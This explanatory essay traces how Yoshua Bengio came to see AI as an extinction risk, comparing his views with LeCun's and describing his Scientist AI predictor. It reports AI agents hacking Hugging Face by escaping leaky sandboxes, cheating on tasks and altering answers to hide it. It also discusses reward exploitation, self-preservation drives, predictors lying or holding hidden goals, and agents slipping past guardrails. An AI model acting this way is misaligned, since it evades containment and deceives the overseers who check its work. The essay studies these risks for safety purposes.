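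Bengio also worried about a risk that did not require superintelligence. Even if researchers found a way to make AI safe, someone might release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed for power. He added that as machines and organisations became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

In his interview with Fridman, Bengio had found the idea of an AI getting loose implausible. A year later, he found it hard "to completely deny" the possibility that machines might one day defeat people's attempts to give them harmless objectives. But he did not expect this in the near future, and he agreed with LeCun that the problem was quite different from the *Terminator* stories in the media. He concluded only that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the participants in the debate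 did not significantly change their minds.

Russell probably influenced Bengio more through *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping advanced AI under control, which Bengio read before publication. In the Facebook discussion, Bengio praised Russell's proposal that an AI should be uncertain about the consequences of its actions and avoid any that might hurt people. Bengio wrote in 2023 that the book had made him more aware of the danger, but he had still expected the danger to become relevant only in the distant future, and he had continued his research as before.

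## The change of mind in 2023 and his explanations of it

Bengio read Stuart Russell's book in 2019 but did not change his research plans. ChatGPT, the conversational language model that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, unsettled him.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

In his August 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures. He took the incoherent text it sometimes produced as a sign that it was still far from system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate, step-by-step reasoning as opposed to fast intuition. Within a month or two he was impressed. He thought the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He had not expected this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and more or better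 training, with no new design principles.

That spring he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next day, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies telling the BBC or anyone else that. He had said the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built a career on doing something useful. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his own research was good for humanity.

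### A shorter timeline

Bengio wrote in the essay that he had once thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also written after GPT-4 came out, gives the same new range, but for superhuman AI and with 95 percent confidence. It gives his old range as 20 to 100 years.

Neither version of the old range matches the ten to 100 years he had given Toshie Takahashi in 2019, which would run from 2029 to 2119. His 2023 range, 2028 to 2043, starts only one year earlier but ends 76 years earlier.

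His new estimate did not assume that bigger networks would be enough. In the FAQ he still agreed that AI was "missing fundamental pieces", much as he had told Fridman. But he had spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the missing reasoning, and if language was already solved, that work could be close to the last step. He also answered a version of his own old argument that behind each hill there are more hills. "Very true," he wrote, but he added that there might be no further hill and that companies were spending billions to find out.

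### Fast learners that nobody could control

Bengio also came to think that AI was less likely to stop at human level. He credited Geoffrey Hinton with the argument that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass people, because computers calculate exactly and can pass on what they have learned much faster. Speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that speed, a network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would take some 13,000 years to transmit, compared with less than three minutes over a link of 100 gigabits per second. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since a well-chosen sentence may convey more than millions of parameters. Still, thousands of copies of one network can train on different material and then pool the results, which people cannot do.

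He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Nobody had known how in 2018 either, but he could say then that current AI was nothing like the machines people feared. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that turned a language model into an agent pursuing goals on the internet, showed how easily someone could make current AI resemble those machines. People could also give a harmless model malicious aims by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples.

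### From improbability to precaution

In 2018 Bengio had gone almost directly from "very unlikely" to "not a pressing question". His essay separates the two claims, using a 1939 discussion between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that both could be right, Fermi about what a scientist should claim and Szilard about what a decision-maker should do.

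In the FAQ he proposed a way to estimate the danger from four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: existing defences then prevent the catastrophe.

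The risk is *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). If *A* is 50 percent, *B* and *C* are 20 percent each, and the defences work nine times out of ten, the risk is 1.8 percent. If an AI never goes wrong by itself, *C* is zero, but the risk is still 1 percent because a person can cause the catastrophe on purpose. In 2018 Bengio had treated misuse as a present problem and extinction as a remote one, but in this formula misuse is one of the routes to catastrophe.

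Bengio's estimates of the probability of catastrophe are guesses, and he has become less willing to give them. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin reminded him in the 80,000 Hours interview of a 20 percent estimate from 2023, he declined to update it, saying that nobody had the data to calculate such a figure. His argument requires only that the chance is not negligible, and he called even 1 percent unacceptable. By October 2026 he had gone further, writing in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter published by the news site Transformer, that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" (Bengio, 2026). Taken literally, that would rule out his own safety proposal, for which he promises only a very small probability of disaster. The 2023 version of his argument is easier to defend, though it leaves open how much people should give up to reduce a risk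 they cannot measure.

### How his explanations changed

In the essay, Bengio mostly attributes the change to new evidence and to arguments he had understood but not taken to heart. He wrote that he had grasped Russell's case "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for his career. He already gave a psychological explanation as well, writing that people want to see their work as good and that he had been "somehow looking the other way".

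By 2026, Bengio's main explanation for his earlier view was motivated reasoning, which means believing something because it is comfortable. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that Bengio blamed "motivated cognition", in which people keep out thoughts that "threaten who we think we are". In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April, he said that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off. He said he did this to feel good about his work, and that money had nothing to do with it. In his October letter he wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning".

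Bengio's earlier statements support his explanation that he believed advanced AI was far off. He asked Fridman who knew what AI would be like in 50 years, and he told Ford that superintelligence was science fiction. Some other details of his account have become more definite over time. According to the letter, he used to tell himself that others would "necessarily" find fixes before it was too late. In the 2019 Facebook debate he was less confident and said it was "not clear" that people could manage the problem for sure. The letter also gives ChatGPT's release as the moment when he felt he had no choice. In 2023 he remembered first looking for its mistakes, then growing concerned gradually over the winter and spring. That account is more credible because he wrote it within months of the events.

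Bengio has been too kind to his former self in one respect. In his 2023 essay, he criticises people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, but he does not mention that he had used the phrase himself. When Wiblin brought up his 2019 remark to *The New York Times* that such fears were "ridiculous", Bengio said he thought he had meant the *Terminator* scenario, including time travel, and that he rarely used words like that.

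A recording cannot show whether Bengio was protecting his self-image in 2018. He reached a comfortable conclusion without evidence about dates or probabilities, as a motivated reasoner would, but so would someone who had not thought very hard about it. He also readily said that AI could destroy jobs and help build a surveillance state, so such a motive, if he had one, did not stop him from criticising his field in general. It also cannot explain why he changed his mind when he did, because he wanted to feel good about his work both before and after ChatGPT.

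Bengio says a second emotion, love for his children, overcame the first. He told Wiblin that he could not have lived with himself if he had carried on and ignored what might happen to them. But he already had children in 2018, so love for them does not by itself explain the change. Since then, he had gained a grandson, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay, and machines had become able to hold a conversation. The simplest reading is that the evidence made the danger seem close, and love for his family then made it hard to put aside.

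### LeCun and the argument from motive

Yann LeCun drew a different conclusion from the same systems. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, and in October 2026 he was not worried "at all" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He blamed the laboratories' poor security for an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

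In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun gave further reasons for dismissing fears of an AI takeover, reported in Korean by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called a takeover science fiction because current AI was not clever enough to control humanity. He said it mostly reproduced existing knowledge outside mathematics and software, and understood the physical world poorly. He also argued that no all-powerful machine would suddenly appear, because progress came gradually in many fields, and that with proper safety standards developing AI would be safer than building a jet.

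Bengio believed much of this in 2018. Both men thought then that networks lacked a model of the world, and both still think something is missing, but they disagree about how much that matters. Bengio argued in the FAQ that an AI could be dangerous without beating people at everything, since one that mastered language but not robotics could still manipulate people or pay them to act for it. He also describes the recent incidents differently. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it.

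These descriptions are compatible if the agents pursued their assigned tasks by forbidden means, which is the failure Russell illustrated with the coffee robot. LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the July attack. It is less reassuring that a leading laboratory had not built them despite having every reason to, and a more capable agent will be harder to contain.

LeCun also attributes his opponents' views to their motives. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and that some suffer from "paranoia". Wiblin had raised the difficulty with such explanations to Bengio in April, saying that if researchers dismiss the danger to feel good about their work, safety advocates may exaggerate it for the same reason, or because they have read too much science fiction. Wiblin found such accusations unpersuasive when people made them against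 him, and added that many people with no financial stake in AI also see no serious problem.

Bengio agreed that the arguments have to be answered one by one, and said that he and Wiblin might be wrong. He said he had looked for a while for someone who could reassure him, but nobody had succeeded. His theory of motives may help to explain why he was wrong before, but it isn't evidence that his current view is right. The theory also applies to his hopes, because he now runs an organisation built on his own solution, and its success would make him feel very good about his work.

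### Scientist AI

Bengio has also reversed his view of agents. In 2018 he wanted machines to learn by acting on the world, and he praised reinforcement learning. About five years later he showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." He objects that rewarding a system for results in the world gives it goals that nobody chose, such as staying switched on, and teaches it to exploit flaws in the reward. He thinks training a model to imitate human text adds to the problem, because the model may pick up people's drive for self-preservation.

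Scientist AI is his design for a system without such goals. It estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and it differs from a language model mainly in its data and training objective. A program first labels nearly all text as something that somebody said. A much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs, has a separate label for facts. The network must then explain the data. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it must estimate the probability that the Earth *is* flat, and it can better explain the posts as the result of a shared false belief. Users ask their questions in the form reserved for facts, so the answer should be the system's estimate of what is true, not a prediction of what a person would say.

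Scientist AI keeps the causal modelling that Bengio favoured in 2018. He still expects a system that learns causes and effects to cope better with new situations. In 2018 he wanted a machine to discover them through its own interventions, such as unscrewing the bulb in the room with the switch. Scientist AI can learn them from records of interventions made by others.

Bengio has removed any reward for the consequences of a prediction. Suppose people trust an AI so much that its election forecast decides the result. Whichever candidate it predicted would win, so a system rewarded for being right could choose the winner. One rewarded for accuracy over many years might lie to make the world easier to predict. Under what Bengio calls consequence invariance, each round of training may use only how well the predictor explains a fixed set of past data, so what happens after it gives an answer can't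 affect that round.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a mathematical bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones with the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The team argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. It expects *C* to be small because nothing in the training favours such a pattern.

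The paper proves the inequality but does not prove that the values in it are small, which the argument requires. A network might develop hidden goals that happen to coincide with low error, which would make *C* large. The bound also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and the paper sets requirements for labelling the data without providing a finished method.

### Agents again, and the race against time

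Companies want AI that acts, so a pure predictor may find few buyers. It would first serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an existing agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. A separate program holds the goal and makes the plan, and the predictor assesses whether the patch is safe.

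In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that he was extending the design to agents. One can use an honest predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then take the best one. The danger is that a clever agent will search for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio's remedy is to use the same network for both the agent and the guardrail, and to train it to avoid actions whose harm it cannot estimate reliably. He said that similar mathematics would give similar guarantees, but the paper with Richardson explicitly leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor for other work. The guarantee therefore covers only the predictor for now, which is the part of the plan least like what he hoped for in 2018.

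Wiblin reports two criticisms of the whole approach, that it may work less well in practice than in theory and that it may arrive too late to matter. The second is hard to answer because an agent may get past a less capable guardrail, and building one that matches the best models would cost billions. LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from donors by April. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. Bengio considers hundreds of millions enough for a proof of concept, but he expects the version for agents to take "more years than months".

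He plans to start with small models and with fine-tuned versions of existing ones, which would lose the mathematical guarantee but might still be more honest. A guardrail of this kind could give researchers time to develop the full design. He admits that the approach may not work but says it would be irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund it alongside other methods, but not to be confident in it. Yet he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" since three years earlier, when he felt "desperate". Most of that rise comes from his own theoretical work.

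### What he now asks the public to discuss

His public warnings have still become more urgent. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he said humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs safeguards like those on nuclear arms. A week later, on 23 September, he published his speech to the UN Security Council, in which he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. He called for licences and compulsory liability insurance, and wanted developers to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. In his October letter, he urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In late November, CBS News quoted his latest warning in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

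Bengio had already raised misuse and concentrated power as concerns in his 2018 interview with Fridman. At that time he already distrusted companies to regulate themselves and wanted international rules. He has since added loss of control to his concerns, though it is not always his greatest fear. In April, encouraged by his progress on Scientist AI, he said that a worldwide dictatorship built on AI was probably more likely than a catastrophe from loss of control. Such a dictatorship would be a much larger version of the "Big Brother society" he had described to Ford.

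In 2018 Bengio suspected that talk of superintelligence was distracting people from problems such as jobs and discrimination. He now has the opposite worry. He told Wiblin that jobs and the effects of AI on children now catch the public's attention, and that governments might regulate those but not the more serious dangers.
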